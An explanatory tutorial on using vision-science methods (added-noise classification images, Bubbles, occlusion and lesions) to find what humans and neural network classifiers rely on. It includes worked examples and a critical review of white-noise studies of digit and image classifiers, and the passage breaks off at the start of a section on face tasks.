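# Bubbles, classification images and lesions: using vision-science methods to find what a neural network relies on

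## What the methods measure and how to choose between them

A person recognising a face and a neural network labelling a photograph both rely on some parts of the picture more than others. Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) point out in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* that people are not conscious of which parts they use, so they cannot simply report them. An image classifier outputs only labels. Vision scientists therefore alter the picture, record the answers and work out which parts mattered. The same experiments can be run on networks, so *observer* here means any person, animal or network that gives the answers.

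Researchers mostly use four methods to find what an observer relies on. They can add visual noise, which is random flecks of light and dark, to a picture. With Bubbles, they show the picture through a few randomly placed holes in a screen. With occlusion, they cover one patch of the picture at a time. With a *lesion*, which machine-learning researchers usually call ablation, they remove or disable part of the observer instead of changing the picture. Added noise and Bubbles are both forms of *reverse correlation*, in which the experimenter varies a stimulus at random over many trials and relates the variations to the responses.

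### Where the methods came from

Lesion studies are the oldest of these methods. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient nicknamed "Tan", after the only sound he could make. He found damage in the left frontal lobe and inferred that the region served speech, as *History, citoarchitecture and neurophysiology of human and non human primates' parietal lobe* recounts. Later high-resolution scans of Broca's cases showed that the damage was larger and nearer the midline than he had described, according to *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*. Reverse correlation entered neuroscience through de Boer and Kuyper's 1968 work on hearing. It got its name because the experimenter starts from each nerve impulse and looks back at the stimulus that came just before it, as *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology* (Ringach and Shapley, 2004) explains. In 1975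 Erich Sutter used this method to map a cell in a cat's visual cortex with tape recordings and a camera. Each impulse triggered an exposure, so the stimuli that preceded impulses added up on the film.

Albert Ahumada brought the same idea to the study of human judgements. *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001) traces it to experiments on hearing tones in noise. In 1971 Ahumada and Lovell related listeners' ratings to the energy at each frequency. Listeners weighted the frequencies differently depending on whether a tone was present, which contradicts a simple linear filter. Ahumada's first visual study followed in 1996. Gosselin and Schyns (2001) introduced the random holes in *Bubbles* to find what people use in recognition tasks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over photographs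 to learn whether a network located the object or relied on its surroundings. They also removed whole layers of the network and measured the effect on its performance.

### Trials, thresholds and class scores

A *trial* is one presentation and one response. In each trial of an experiment in *Troubles with bubbles* (Murray and Gold, 2004), the observer fixed their gaze for 400 milliseconds, then saw a picture for 200 milliseconds. The observer then pressed one of two keys to say whether a square-like figure was fat or thin, and a sound indicated whether the response was correct. A one-hour session had 1,200 to 1,500 trials. The experiment used a *two-choice task*, which has two possible pictures, or signals, and two possible responses, so guessing gives 50% correct.

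Experimenters make the task hard enough that observers sometimes make mistakes. If an observer is always right, the noise never changes the responses, so the responses can't show which parts of the noise matter. Ahumada noticed that averages of the noise over error trials looked clearer than averages over correct trials. The *threshold* is the difficulty at which an observer reaches a chosen score, often around 75% correct. One way to stay near it is to use a staircase, which makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after each mistake. This holds performance at about 71%.

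A *convolutional network* turns an image into scores through a series of layers. Zeiler and Fergus's network took a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slid 96 small filters across it, each a grid of 7 by 7 weights, and computed how well the image matched the filter at each position. It then set negative values to zero, kept the largest value in each small neighbourhood and rescaled the output. Four more convolutional layers each processed the previous layer's output in a similar way. Two further layers combined values from the whole image, and a final layer produced a probability for each of 1,000 classes. Training on 1.3 million labelled images set the filters' weights.

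A *unit* is one of the simple elements that make up a neural network. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes how a unit combines its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on a transformed result. A *class score* is the network's output for one class. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) treats it as the amount of evidence for that class. The network's decision is the class with the largest score or, if there is only one score, whether that score passes a cut-off. Machine-learning researchers often call this cut-off a threshold, but vision scientists call it a *criterion* and use "threshold" for the difficulty of the task.

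An experimenter can read a network's class scores directly, but a person in a two-choice task gives only a key press. People also sometimes respond differently to the same picture, a variation called *internal noise*. A trained network normally gives identical scores to identical pictures, so it has no internal noise unless the experimenter adds some.

### The linear amplifier model

The *linear amplifier model* is a model observer simple enough to show exactly what each method recovers. It has a *template*, a set of weights with one weight for each location in the image. The observer multiplies every pixel by the weight at the same location, adds up the products, adds internal noise and compares the total with a criterion. In symbols:

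s = (image · T) + Z

The observer answers X if s ≥ a, and Y otherwise. T is the template, Z is the internal noise, a is the criterion, and the dot means multiply and sum. Ahumada placed the internal noise in the criterion instead, which gives the same responses. Murray and Gold regard the model as a good first approximation to many human judgements and a starting point for more complex models.

Ahumada's 1996 study used a vernier task, in which the observer judges whether two short lines, end to end, are level. The left line stayed put, and the right line was either level with it or one pixel higher. The task shrinks to four pixels without losing its point. Let 1 stand for a pixel that is part of a line and 0 for background:

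| Location | X: right line raised | Y: lines level | Difference image (X − Y) | Observer's template T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Lower left | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Lower right | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The *difference image* is one signal minus the other. In white noise, where every pixel varies independently, it is the best template for telling the two signals apart. It is blank on the left because the left line never moves and so carries no information about the answer.

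This observer nevertheless compares the two lines. Without internal noise, the raised picture gives s = 2 and the level picture gives s = 0, so a criterion of 1 separates them. Ahumada measures a template's efficiency by its squared correlation with the best template, which here is one half. In white noise, this observer therefore needs twice the signal energy to do as well as an observer who looks only at the line on the right.

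### Four questions about one observer

To find out what sways the response, the experimenter adds noise. If the noise brightens the upper-left pixel of the raised picture by 1.5, s falls from 2 to 0.5 and the observer wrongly answers "level", although that pixel is blank in both signals. The experimenter combines such effects over many trials into a *classification image*, a map of how added noise at each location pushes the observer towards one response or the other. For a linear amplifier observer, this map is proportional to the template, so it shows all four pixels, including the useless left-hand ones.

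A classification image gives the observer's weights but can leave open how the observer arrives at them. In Ahumada's 1996 experiment, an ideal observer would have put weight only on the right, but the map from 1,600 trials showed weight on both sides. Ahumada explained this by suggesting that the observer was unsure of the exact position of the lines and had to compare them. In 1998, Beard and Ahumada tried to settle whether people judge the tilt of the whole figure or the positions of its parts, but the maps were consistent with both theories.

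Bubbles measures which locations help the observer answer correctly when little else is visible. In the four-pixel example, each pixel shows through the screen on half the trials, and hidden pixels take the background value. Assume there is no internal noise and the criterion is lowered to 0.5, which keeps the two responses equally frequent. The observer is then right on seven trials in eight when the upper-right pixel shows and on five in eight when it is hidden. The lower-right pixel has the same effect. For either left-hand pixel, the observer is right on six trials in eight whether it shows or not. The *bubbles image*, a map of the locations that help when visible, therefore highlights only the two right-hand pixels.

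Murray and Gold point out that the fixed line in a vernier task can serve as a landmark that helps people judge where the other line is. If a person uses it this way, the fixed line would show up in their bubbles image even though it carries no information by itself, and the linear amplifier model would not describe that person accurately.

An *occlusion map* records how far the score for a particular image falls when each patch is covered in turn. Suppose the image is the raised picture, the score is s, and each cover has the background value. Covering the lower-left or the upper-right pixel lowers s from 2 to 1, and covering either of the others has no effect. The resulting map differs from both the classification image and the bubbles image for the same observer.

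The map also depends on the choice of cover. If the experimenter uses a mid-grey of 0.5 instead, covering any one of the four pixels lowers s by the same 0.5, and the map is flat, even though the observer and the picture have not changed. This is a small example of *missingness bias*, the distortion of an output by the way image regions are removed.

**Which internal part is needed?** The first three methods use only the observer's inputs and responses. A lesion disables an internal part, so we have to specify what the parts are. In this example, one unit computes the height of the left line (upper left minus lower left), and another does the same for the right line. The signal s is the right unit's output minus the left unit's, plus internal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The intact observer is right about 98% of the time. If we set the right unit's output to zero, s has the same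 average for both pictures, so the observer can only guess.

Setting the left unit's output to zero reduces accuracy to about 75%, because it lowers both pictures' values of s by 1 but leaves the criterion unchanged. The two values still differ by 2, as before, and moving the criterion from 1 to 0 restores accuracy to 98%. The lesion therefore shows that this observer, as it stood, depended on the left unit, but not that the unit supplied information about the answer.

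| Question and method | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter records | What comes back | Result for the four-pixel observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sways the response? Added noise | Random values added to every pixel | The response on each trial | Classification image | Weight at all four pixels |
| What helps a correct answer? Bubbles | Which locations are visible | Whether each response is correct | Bubbles image | The two right-hand pixels |
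| What is missed when covered? Occlusion | One patch of one image at a time | The score, or the drop in accuracy | Occlusion map | Lower left and upper right, for the raised picture with a background cover |
| Which internal part is needed? Lesion | A unit, layer or brain region | Performance before and after | A loss of performance for each part | 50% correct without the right unit, 75% without the left |

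### Choosing a method

Murray and Gold argue that, if the linear amplifier model holds, a classification image contains everything about the observer except the strength of the internal noise. Researchers can calculate the bubbles image from it, essentially by multiplying the template by the difference image point by point and blurring the result. They can't calculate the classification image from the bubbles image, because the product is zero wherever the two signals agree. Gosselin and Schyns had argued that the two methods complement each other. Murray and Gold accept Bubbles as adequate for someone who wants to know only what helps a correct answer, but they warn that showing fragments can change how people do the task.

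Their argument is weaker for networks because it assumes a linear observer. Ringach and Shapley describe an extension in which noise still recovers the weights of a linear stage when certain kinds of nonlinear stage follow it, as in a simple model of a spiking neuron. But a deep network stacks many linear and nonlinear stages, so a single template may not describe the whole network. Ringach and Shapley add that nonlinear systems can give different maps under dense noise, which changes every location at once, and sparse noise, which changes only a few. A researcher who runs both added noise and Bubbles on a network should therefore expect the results to disagree sometimes, even when neither experiment went wrong.

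Occlusion serves a different purpose, which is to explain one decision about one image. It takes little computation on a network. A square that moves in steps of eight pixels across a 224-pixel image stops at about 780 places, and each stop takes one run. The same procedure would not work well on a person, who would learn the answer long before seeing the photograph 780 times. An occlusion map is one kind of *attribution map*, which is any map that scores each pixel or region for its part in a network's output. Another is the *random-mask map*, an average of many random masks, each weighted by the network's score on the masked image. It is similar to the bubbles image but uses a graded score in place of right and wrong answers.

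Lesions require access to the inside of the observer, so they can't be used on a network that outsiders can only send pictures to. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* that lesions can identify regions that a function needs, whereas correlational imaging of activity finds regions that are merely involved. In patients, however, nobody assigned the damage, and earlier strokes or other impairments may explain the deficit, as *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* points out. Networks avoid this problem because the experimenter picks the unit to lesion and can test the same network before and after. To argue that two parts do different jobs, researchers look for a *double dissociation*, in which one lesion impairs task A and spares task B, while another impairs B and spares A.

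Researchers can also combine the methods. *Fifteen years of research in high-level vision with classification images* (Gosselin, 2017) counts among the field's landmark results the discovery that damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, affects how people spontaneously process the eyes in a face. Mapping which parts of the face people used traced the loss to the eyes, whereas a drop in accuracy would have shown only that something was lost.

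## Measuring a classification image with added noise

An experiment with added noise uses two signals, X and Y, such as the raised and level vernier lines, or a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7. On each trial the computer picks one signal at random and adds a new *noise field*, an array with one random number per pixel. The numbers usually come from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, so the noise is as likely to brighten a pixel as to darken it. The observer answers X or Y, and the experimenter records the signal, the response and the noise field.

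The noise fields take up most of the storage. *FastACI* (Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet, 2025) describes a toolbox for similar experiments with sound. The toolbox can save only the random seeds and regenerate the noise from them later. For one study with 49 sets of 4,000 sounds, this reduces the storage needed from 5.35 gigabytes to less than 1.5 megabytes.

After the last trial, the experimenter sorts the noise fields into four classes by signal and response, and averages each class pixel by pixel. N_XY, for example, is the average noise on trials where the signal was X and the observer answered Y. The classification image C adds the two averages for X responses and subtracts the two for Y responses:

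C = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY)

These averages include only the noise. An observer who performs above chance answers X mostly when the signal is X, so averaging the whole stimuli would make the difference image appear in the map, whatever the observer's template.

Take the four-pixel observer from the vernier example, with its template T and criterion of 1. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at each pixel and there is no internal noise. The observer is then right on 69% of trials, and the averages come out as follows:

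| Class | Signal | Response | Share of trials | Expected average noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XX | Raised | Raised | 35% | +0.25 T |
| XY | Raised | Level | 15% | −0.57 T |
| YX | Level | Raised | 15% | +0.57 T |
| YY | Level | Level | 35% | −0.25 T |

The classification image is 1.65 T. The averages over error trials are more than twice as strong as those over correct trials, because only unusual noise turns a right answer into a wrong one. This is why Ahumada's error trials gave clearer pictures, even though there were fewer.

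A network can do the same task if the experimenter compares its scores for the two classes and counts the higher one as the response. The signals have to be weak enough that the network sometimes makes mistakes. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, mixed signal and noise in varying proportions and ran about ten million trials on a network trained to tell 1 from 7 and another trained to tell 5 from 6. The maps showed the regions that favoured one digit over the other. They grew fainter as the share of noise rose, but kept a similar form even when the images contained no signal.

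### Why the map has the shape of the template

Murray and Gold state that, for a linear amplifier observer, the expected classification image is the template multiplied by a constant:

E[C] = kT

To prove it, split the noise field N into a multiple of the template and a remainder R:

N = bT + R, where b = (N · T) / (T · T)

This choice of b makes R · T zero, so R adds nothing to the observer's total. Only the signal, the internal noise and b can affect the response.

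In Gaussian white noise, R is also statistically independent of b, because the noise has the same variance in every direction and its components along perpendicular directions are independent. The response therefore carries no information about R, so R averages to zero in each of the four classes, leaving T multiplied by the average value of b.

The observer answers X when the total is high, so b is above zero on average for X responses and below zero for Y responses. The formula adds the averages for X responses and subtracts those for Y responses, so all four classes contribute positively and k is positive.

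The observer's accuracy, criterion and internal noise change k but not the shape of the map. If we give the four-pixel observer internal noise with a standard deviation of 2, the same as the added noise produces in its total, k drops from 1.65 to 1.15 and the map's values at all four pixels shrink by the same proportion.

The argument also applies to each signal separately, so a map from the X trials alone should have the same shape as a map from the Y trials alone, apart from sampling error. If the shapes differ by more than that, the observer is not a linear amplifier. This check needs no new data.

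### Combining the four averages

The formula gives equal weight to averages that rest on different numbers of trials. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler looked in 2002 for the weighted sum of noise fields that best recovers a template. For the linear amplifier model, we can work out the best weights from the table. A good weight for each average is its expected strength times its number of trials. Averages from correct trials are weaker than those from errors but rest on more trials, and for an observer with no bias towards either response, the two products are equal. Equal weights are therefore the best choice for such an observer.

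A biased observer is different. Suppose the four-pixel observer raises its criterion from 1 to 2. It now answers "raised" on half of the raised trials but on only 16% of the level ones. The best sum is

C = 0.40 (N_XX − N_XY) + 0.24 (N_YX − N_YY)

which gives more weight to the signal on which the responses split more evenly. The improvement over equal weights is worth about 6% more trials, so a mild bias is hardly a reason to abandon the simple formula.

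One can also correlate the noise at each pixel with the observer's responses. Osses and colleagues note that this gives the same map, up to a constant, as subtracting the average noise for one response from the average noise for the other, if the observer is unbiased and the noise is equally variable everywhere. The second condition can fail unnoticed. Their sounds faded in and out, so the noise varied less at the beginning and end, and subtraction gave those moments small weights whether or not the listener used them. Dividing the noise at each location by its standard deviation removes the problem.

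Researchers can also fit all the weights at once with a regression that predicts the response from the whole noise field. This works poorly when there are more weights than trials. One data set that Osses and colleagues analysed had 4,000 trials and 5,504 weights, many of them for neighbouring and highly correlated locations, and an ordinary fit was too noisy to interpret. They recommend adding a penalty for implausible maps. One penalty discourages abrupt jumps between neighbouring weights. Another favours maps in which most weights are zero except in a few smooth patches, which suits consonants because listeners identify them from brief cues in narrow frequency bands. The experimenter chooses the penalty strength that best predicts responses left out of the fit. The two penalties give visibly different maps of the same data, so readers need to know which penalty produced a map.

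### Choosing the noise

White pixel noise requires no assumption about what the template looks like, but it is inefficient because most of its variation is fine detail that many observers ignore. Smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together, affects the observer's responses more. Murray and Gold suggest that Bubbles may appear to need fewer trials only because of its low resolution, and that added noise might need just as few if experimenters smoothed it.

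Smoothing the noise, however, also blurs the map. The expected map becomes kΣT instead of kT, where Σ is the noise's covariance matrix, which lists how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* gives the standard correction, which is to multiply each noise field by the inverse of Σ before averaging. But where the noise hardly varies, the inverse multiplies small estimation errors by large numbers. In *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, the maps for the most heavily smoothed scans were the most variable for this reason. Leaving the map blurred and reporting its resolution is often safer.

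A third option is to build the noise from components of real images. Borji and Lin followed a method that Greene and colleagues had used with natural scenes. They described each of 60,000 training digits as a sum of 960 Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches of different sizes, positions and orientations. They found the 250 combinations of wavelets that captured 96.1% of the variation between digits. They added random amounts of these combinations together to make a noise image with faint strokes and curves.

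Such noise needs fewer trials because there are 250 numbers to estimate instead of 784, one for each pixel. But every map made with it is a mixture of digit components. The covariance Σ contains the typical shapes of digits, and the uncorrected average multiplies the template by Σ, so a map could look like a digit partly because of the noise. A simple control is to run the same noise through an untrained network of the same design and see whether its maps also look like digits.

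Experiments with sound involve a similar choice of noise. Osses and colleagues provide two kinds whose loudness fluctuates more than that of white noise, but whose average spectrum is just as flat. They report that both are more efficient than white noise.

### One million noise images and a digit classifier

In their main experiment, Borji and Lin tested a network on noise without any signal. They first trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, until it labelled 99.2% of new digits correctly. They then fed it one million images of white noise, recorded which digit it chose for each, and averaged the images assigned to each digit. This was meant to show what pushes the network towards one of the ten answers when the image contains no digit.

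The maps for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, and began to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images. Weighting each image by the network's confidence made little difference. When Borji and Lin fed the ten maps back to the network, it classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled a 2. The network had labelled most of the noise as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits.

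To measure how much information the maps held, Borji and Lin used them as templates. They multiplied each test digit by all ten maps and chose the map with the largest sum. They did the same with maps from logistic regression, a linear classifier with one set of weights per digit, and with two kinds of template that need either the training data or access to the classifier:

| Templates for MNIST digits | Test accuracy |
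|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% |
| Convolutional network's maps, white noise | 25.8% |
| Convolutional network's maps, image-like noise | 35.5% |
| Logistic regression's maps, white noise | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's own weights | 83.8% |

The network scores 99.2%, so a template that scores 25.8% captures very little of what it does. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method. A map based on few noise images has larger random values, which can make it the best match through their size alone. Borji and Lin suggest trying better distance measures.

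The results were weaker for photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. One million white-noise images gave maps that looked nothing like the classes. Used as templates, these maps still reached 23.71% accuracy, compared with 10% expected from guessing and 28.69% for average training images. Image-like noise lowered the accuracy to 21.67%, so the gain on MNIST did not carry over to pictures whose subjects vary in position and shape.

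For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Borji and Lin used one million image-like noise patterns of 32 by 32 pixels, although the networks had learned from pictures of 224 by 224. ResNet152 never chose 564 of the classes. Using its maps to label the 50,000 test pictures gave the right class for 90 of them (0.18%), where guessing would get 50. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each put all one million patterns into a single class. Because the patterns were the wrong size and derived from another image collection, these results are weak evidence of how the networks handle photographs.

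Leaving out the signals causes much of this trouble, because the experimenter can't control how often the network chooses each class. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, a network assigned 484,047 of a million image-like noise patterns to one class and only three to another, too few to average into a usable map. In a two-choice experiment with weak signals, the experimenter can adjust the difficulty until all four combinations of signal and response have enough trials.

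Borji and Lin tested the method on networks they had trained to rely on a known mark, and it located the mark from the networks' labels alone. In one test, they put a small x-shaped mark in the top left corner of half the zeros in the training set and labelled those zeros as 1. The retrained network still classified clean digits almost perfectly, but it classified every marked zero as a 1. Its classification images for white noise had a strong spot where the mark had been. They got the same result with a mark on half the 8s, and with an H-shaped mark on pictures of birds labelled as cats. The average gradient, which measures how the network's error changes with each pixel, showed the marks less clearly.

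### Whether digit-like maps mean human-like vision

The maps from logistic regression, a network without convolutions and a recurrent network, which reads its input in sequence, did not look like digits. Borji and Lin inferred from this contrast that convolutional networks perhaps extract features in the same way as human vision, but the evidence does not support this.

Logistic regression is the only classifier in the comparison whose true weights are known. To tell digits apart, a linear classifier gives negative weight to strokes that suggest another digit, so its template for a 3 doesn't have to look like a 3. The maps that people found unrecognisable also classified digits much more accurately, at 47.6% against 25.8%. Whether a map looks like a digit is therefore a poor guide to how much it reveals about a classifier.

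People's classification images often do not look like the thing they are judging either. Murray and Gold describe a 2000 study in which Gold and colleagues asked people whether a square-like figure, suggested by four clipped discs at its corners, was fat or thin. The maps showed one or two vertical sides of the figure, including the empty stretch between the discs where people see an illusory edge. When the discs all faced the same way, so that no square appeared, people used the edges of a single disc. Neither strategy is apparent from a picture of the stimulus.

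Borji and Lin did not test people on their digit task, so there is no human map to compare with the network's. Their explanation for the CIFAR-10 results is more convincing. Handwritten digits in MNIST are centred and similar in size, while the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 are not. This difference between the datasets would affect the map of any observer trained on them. A fair test would give people and several networks the same two digits in the same noise and compare the maps pixel by pixel.

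### Averaging the input to a single unit

Neuroscientists use the same idea to find what a single cell responds to. The *spike-triggered average* is the average stimulus that came before an impulse, or spike. If x_i is the stimulus at moment i and y_i is the number of spikes that followed, then

STA = Σ y_i x_i / Σ y_i

For a unit in a network, y_i is the unit's output. The proof for the classification image also applies to a first-layer unit. The part of the noise that leaves the unit's weighted sum unchanged cannot affect its output, so it averages to zero, and the spike-triggered average is proportional to the unit's weights.

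Borji and Lin confirmed this with one million noise patterns. Averages for first-layer units matched their learned weights. Anyone with access to a network can read those weights directly, so the match is mainly useful as a check that the code works. Averages for deeper units showed oriented edges and other structure, but a deeper unit has no single set of weights on the image to compare them with.

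Borji and Lin found that some units in their CIFAR-10 network never responded to noise. To get averages for every unit, they replaced the step that sets negative totals to zero with a function that also passes negative values. This changes the network, so a researcher who has to describe an existing network cannot do it and should instead report that the noise did not activate those units.

If the noise is correlated, the experimenter has to correct the spike-triggered average, as with a classification image. The corrected average is the ordinary least-squares regression of the unit's output on the stimulus.

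### When the average is blank

Some units respond strongly to a pattern but have a spike-triggered average of zero. Let x be the match between the noise and the unit's preferred pattern, scaled to follow a standard normal distribution. Suppose the unit fires when |x| > 1, that is, when the pattern is strongly present in either normal or reversed contrast. This happens on 32% of trials. Half of those have x above 1 and half have x below −1, so the average of x over these trials is 0. An experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the unit does not respond to the pattern.

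The variance reveals it. Among the trials on which the unit fires, all values near zero are missing, and the variance of x is

1 + 2φ(1) / P(|x| > 1) = 1 + 0.484 / 0.317 ≈ 2.5

where φ(1) is the height of the normal curve at 1. Along any other direction in the image, at right angles to the pattern, the variance stays at 1. If the unit did the opposite and fired only when |x| < 1, the variance would fall to about 0.29.

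*Spike-triggered covariance* is the general method for finding such patterns. The experimenter computes how every pair of pixels varies together across the stimuli that made the unit fire, and compares this with the covariance across all stimuli. Directions along which the variance has risen are patterns that excite the unit in either contrast, while those along which it has fallen are patterns that suppress it. The calculation cannot determine which contrast is the "normal" one, because the unit responds the same way to both.

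Units of this kind are easy to make in a network. Two first-layer units can have opposite weights, so that one outputs x when x is positive and the other outputs −x when x is negative. A second-layer unit that adds their outputs and subtracts 1 is active exactly when |x| > 1. Complex cells in the visual cortex also respond to an edge regardless of its contrast, and averaging does not describe them either.

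The method is hard to use on large images because they have so many pairs of pixels. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels and more than 300,000 distinct pairs, counting each pixel with itself, while a 5-by-5 patch has 325. The method is therefore practical for units that respond to a small part of the image, or for noise with few components. Borji and Lin left the method for later work.

### Uncertainty about position

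An observer may know exactly what to look for but not where. Suppose the task is to report a bright dot, and the observer says "dot" if any of three neighbouring pixels exceeds 1.5. It applies a single-pixel template in three places. The dot, when present, always adds 2 to the middle pixel. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.

On blank trials, noise at any of the three pixels can cause a false alarm. The average noise for "dot" responses minus the average for "no dot" responses is 0.74 at all three pixels, so the map shows a bar three pixels wide. This bar is the observer's real template smeared over all the positions the observer considers, not a template the observer uses.

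On trials where the dot was present but the observer missed it, the noise in the middle must have cancelled most of the dot, and it averages −1.14. At the pixels on either side, the noise only had to be low enough not to cause a detection, and it averages −0.14. The map from these misses is a sharp negative image of the template.

Tjan and Nandy used this asymmetry to deal with uncertainty about position. According to *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, they analysed the noise that covered the signal when the observer answered incorrectly, an approach they called a "clamped signal". The signal has to be strong enough, and always in the same place, so that the observer's errors depend on the noise there.

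A convolutional network applies the same filters across the image and takes the maximum response in each neighbourhood, which makes its output less sensitive to a feature's exact position. Its classification images are therefore likely to be blurred, especially if the training pictures show objects in many places. Borji and Lin's shapeless CIFAR-10 maps could be an example. Their experiment used noise without signals, so it had no misses to analyse and could not show whether the template was blurred or absent.

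If the question is not about position, an experimenter can avoid the problem by averaging a measure that does not depend on position. *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels* computed classification images from the power spectrum of each noise field, which records how much contrast the noise has at each orientation and fineness of detail, but not where that contrast is. The resulting map gives the observer's weight for each orientation and fineness of detail.

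### Passing every test of linearity and still not being linear

Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, tried to create the best possible conditions for the linear model. People said which of two brief displays contained a faint patch of vertical stripes. Copies of the target stayed visible above and below the test area, the displays appeared where people were already looking, and they learned after each trial whether they had been right. The study collected 269,700 trials, including those from some variants of the task.

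The signals stayed the same, but the noise was of four kinds, mixed at random. The first was ordinary pixel noise, and the second was vertical bars of random brightness. The third was a sum of striped patches at 12 orientations with random contrasts, and the fourth was a similar sum using 12 stripe widths instead. Each kind gave a classification image along a different dimension.

All four looked linear when taken one at a time. Maps from displays with the target matched maps from displays without it. Neri also computed a second-order map, which uses the covariances of the noise in the four classes instead of the averages. This map should be blank for a linear observer, and it was. Neri then showed people some displays twice to find how often they repeated their answers. A template predicted their individual answers about as well as that consistency allowed.

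The maps from the two kinds of noise were inconsistent with each other. In pixel noise, people gave weight to vertical stripes and none to horizontal ones. In orientation noise, they gave horizontal stripes a negative weight as large as the positive weight on vertical ones. No single template can produce both maps, because horizontal noise can't affect the response of a template with no horizontal component.

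A model with *gain control* can. It computes how well the image matches vertical stripes and divides this by the combined strength of the vertical and horizontal matches:

r = v / √(v² + h²)

Here v is the match with the vertical target and h is the match with horizontal stripes. In pixel noise, h is as often negative as positive. Because the formula squares h, positive and negative values have the same effect on the response and cancel in the average, as in the |x| > 1 example. But Neri's orientation noise always contained some horizontal stripes in the same contrast. More of them made the denominator larger and the response smaller, which produces the negative weight. With no adjustable parameters, the model explained 94% of the variance in the maps for the other three kinds of noise, but only 27% for pixel noise, where the human map was very noisy.

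Neri ran the two linearity tests on the gain-control model, and it passed both in every kind of noise, so an observer can pass without being linear. Passing shows only that a template fairly summarizes how the observer treats one kind of variation under the conditions of that experiment. People did fail the tests in another version of the task, which also displayed horizontal patches at the sides, and the simple gain-control model did not reproduce the failure.

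This matters for mapping networks because many of them rescale their units' outputs in much the same way. A researcher with one map should use it to predict the map for a different kind of noise, and then run that experiment, which takes minutes on a network.

### Sounds, and observers with other inputs

A sound wave is hard to interpret sample by sample, so researchers running listening experiments must choose what to map. Osses and colleagues usually convert each noise into its energy at each time and frequency. They repeated a 1975 experiment by Ahumada and colleagues in which people listened for a short 500-hertz tone in white noise. Four listeners each heard 3,200 sounds. As in 1975, noise energy at the tone's frequency made people more likely to report a tone, both when the tone could occur and just afterwards, while energy at neighbouring frequencies made them less likely to report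 one. Unlike the original listeners, the new listeners also gave positive weight to energy just before the tone.

The toolbox also accepts a computer model in place of the person. Its included models simulate the ear's processing and add a simple decision rule. They are not deep networks, but the procedure would be the same for one. The network would receive the same sounds, its answers would go into the same files, and the same code would compute the map. Researchers can therefore compare people and a model using the same noise and analysis.

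Experimenters can also vary a stimulus without adding noise to every pixel or frequency. In a French word-segmentation experiment included in the toolbox, people heard phrases such as "c'est l'amie" and "c'est la mie", which contain the same speech sounds but divide into words differently. The experimenters resynthesised the phrases with random changes in *prosody*, the melody and rhythm of speech. Sixteen numbers described each version, and 800 trials per person were enough to fit a weight for each number.

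A similar approach would suit language models, whose input is discrete words that can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. The experimenter could vary a few chosen properties of a sentence at random and fit a weight to each. The experimenter could also add Gaussian noise to the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. The proof for white noise would then apply if the model is close to linear over the range of the noise, but the weights would belong to internal dimensions that have no obvious meaning.

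## Running a Bubbles experiment

In a Bubbles experiment, a grey screen hides most of the picture, and small round holes with soft edges reveal parts of it. The holes change position at random from trial to trial, and the experimenter records whether each answer is right.

Bonnar and colleagues used Gosselin and Schyns's method on three tasks with the same set of faces, and their experiment is a good guide to the steps.

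### From a face to a bubbles image

They first split each face into six layers by *spatial frequency*, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across a given width. Fine details such as eyelashes have a high spatial frequency, and the broad shading of the cheeks has a low one. The layers were centred on 2.81, 5.62, 11.25, 22.5, 45 and 90 cycles per face. They kept the coarsest layer fully visible as a background, because an earlier study had found nothing in it that identified a face.

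Each of the other five bands got its own mid-grey mask with Gaussian apertures, which are clear in the middle and fade smoothly to grey. A hole with a sharp edge would have added an outline that was not in the face. The apertures had a standard deviation of 0.13 degrees of visual angle in the finest band and 2.15 in the coarsest, on a picture 5.72 degrees wide, so each showed about three cycles of its band. Finer bands had more apertures, so roughly the same area of the face was visible in every band. The computer then added the masked bands to the background to make the picture for that trial.

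Without separate bands, an aperture over the mouth would reveal its sharp outline and blurred shading together, so the map could not distinguish their effects.

The number of apertures controls the difficulty. Bonnar and colleagues adjusted it to keep people at 75% correct. The masks then go into a ratio, calculated point by point and separately for each band:

B = (sum of masks on correct trials) / (sum of masks on all trials)

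A location that makes no difference has a value equal to the overall accuracy, here 0.75. Higher values mark locations that helped. Bonnar and colleagues kept the locations significantly above 0.75 (p < 0.01) and multiplied the face by them to get a picture of only the useful parts.

Dividing by all the masks corrects for locations that happened to show more often. Murray and Gold note that this correction is small after a few hundred trials. Some researchers subtract instead. *Reading between Eye Saccades*, a study of word recognition, summed the masks for correct trials and subtracted the sum for incorrect trials. Participants were right 51% of the time, so the two sums nearly cancelled wherever visibility made no difference. At 75% correct, there are three correct trials for every error, and subtracting the sums would give positive values everywhere. Subtracting the average masks avoids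 this.

### What people used in three face tasks

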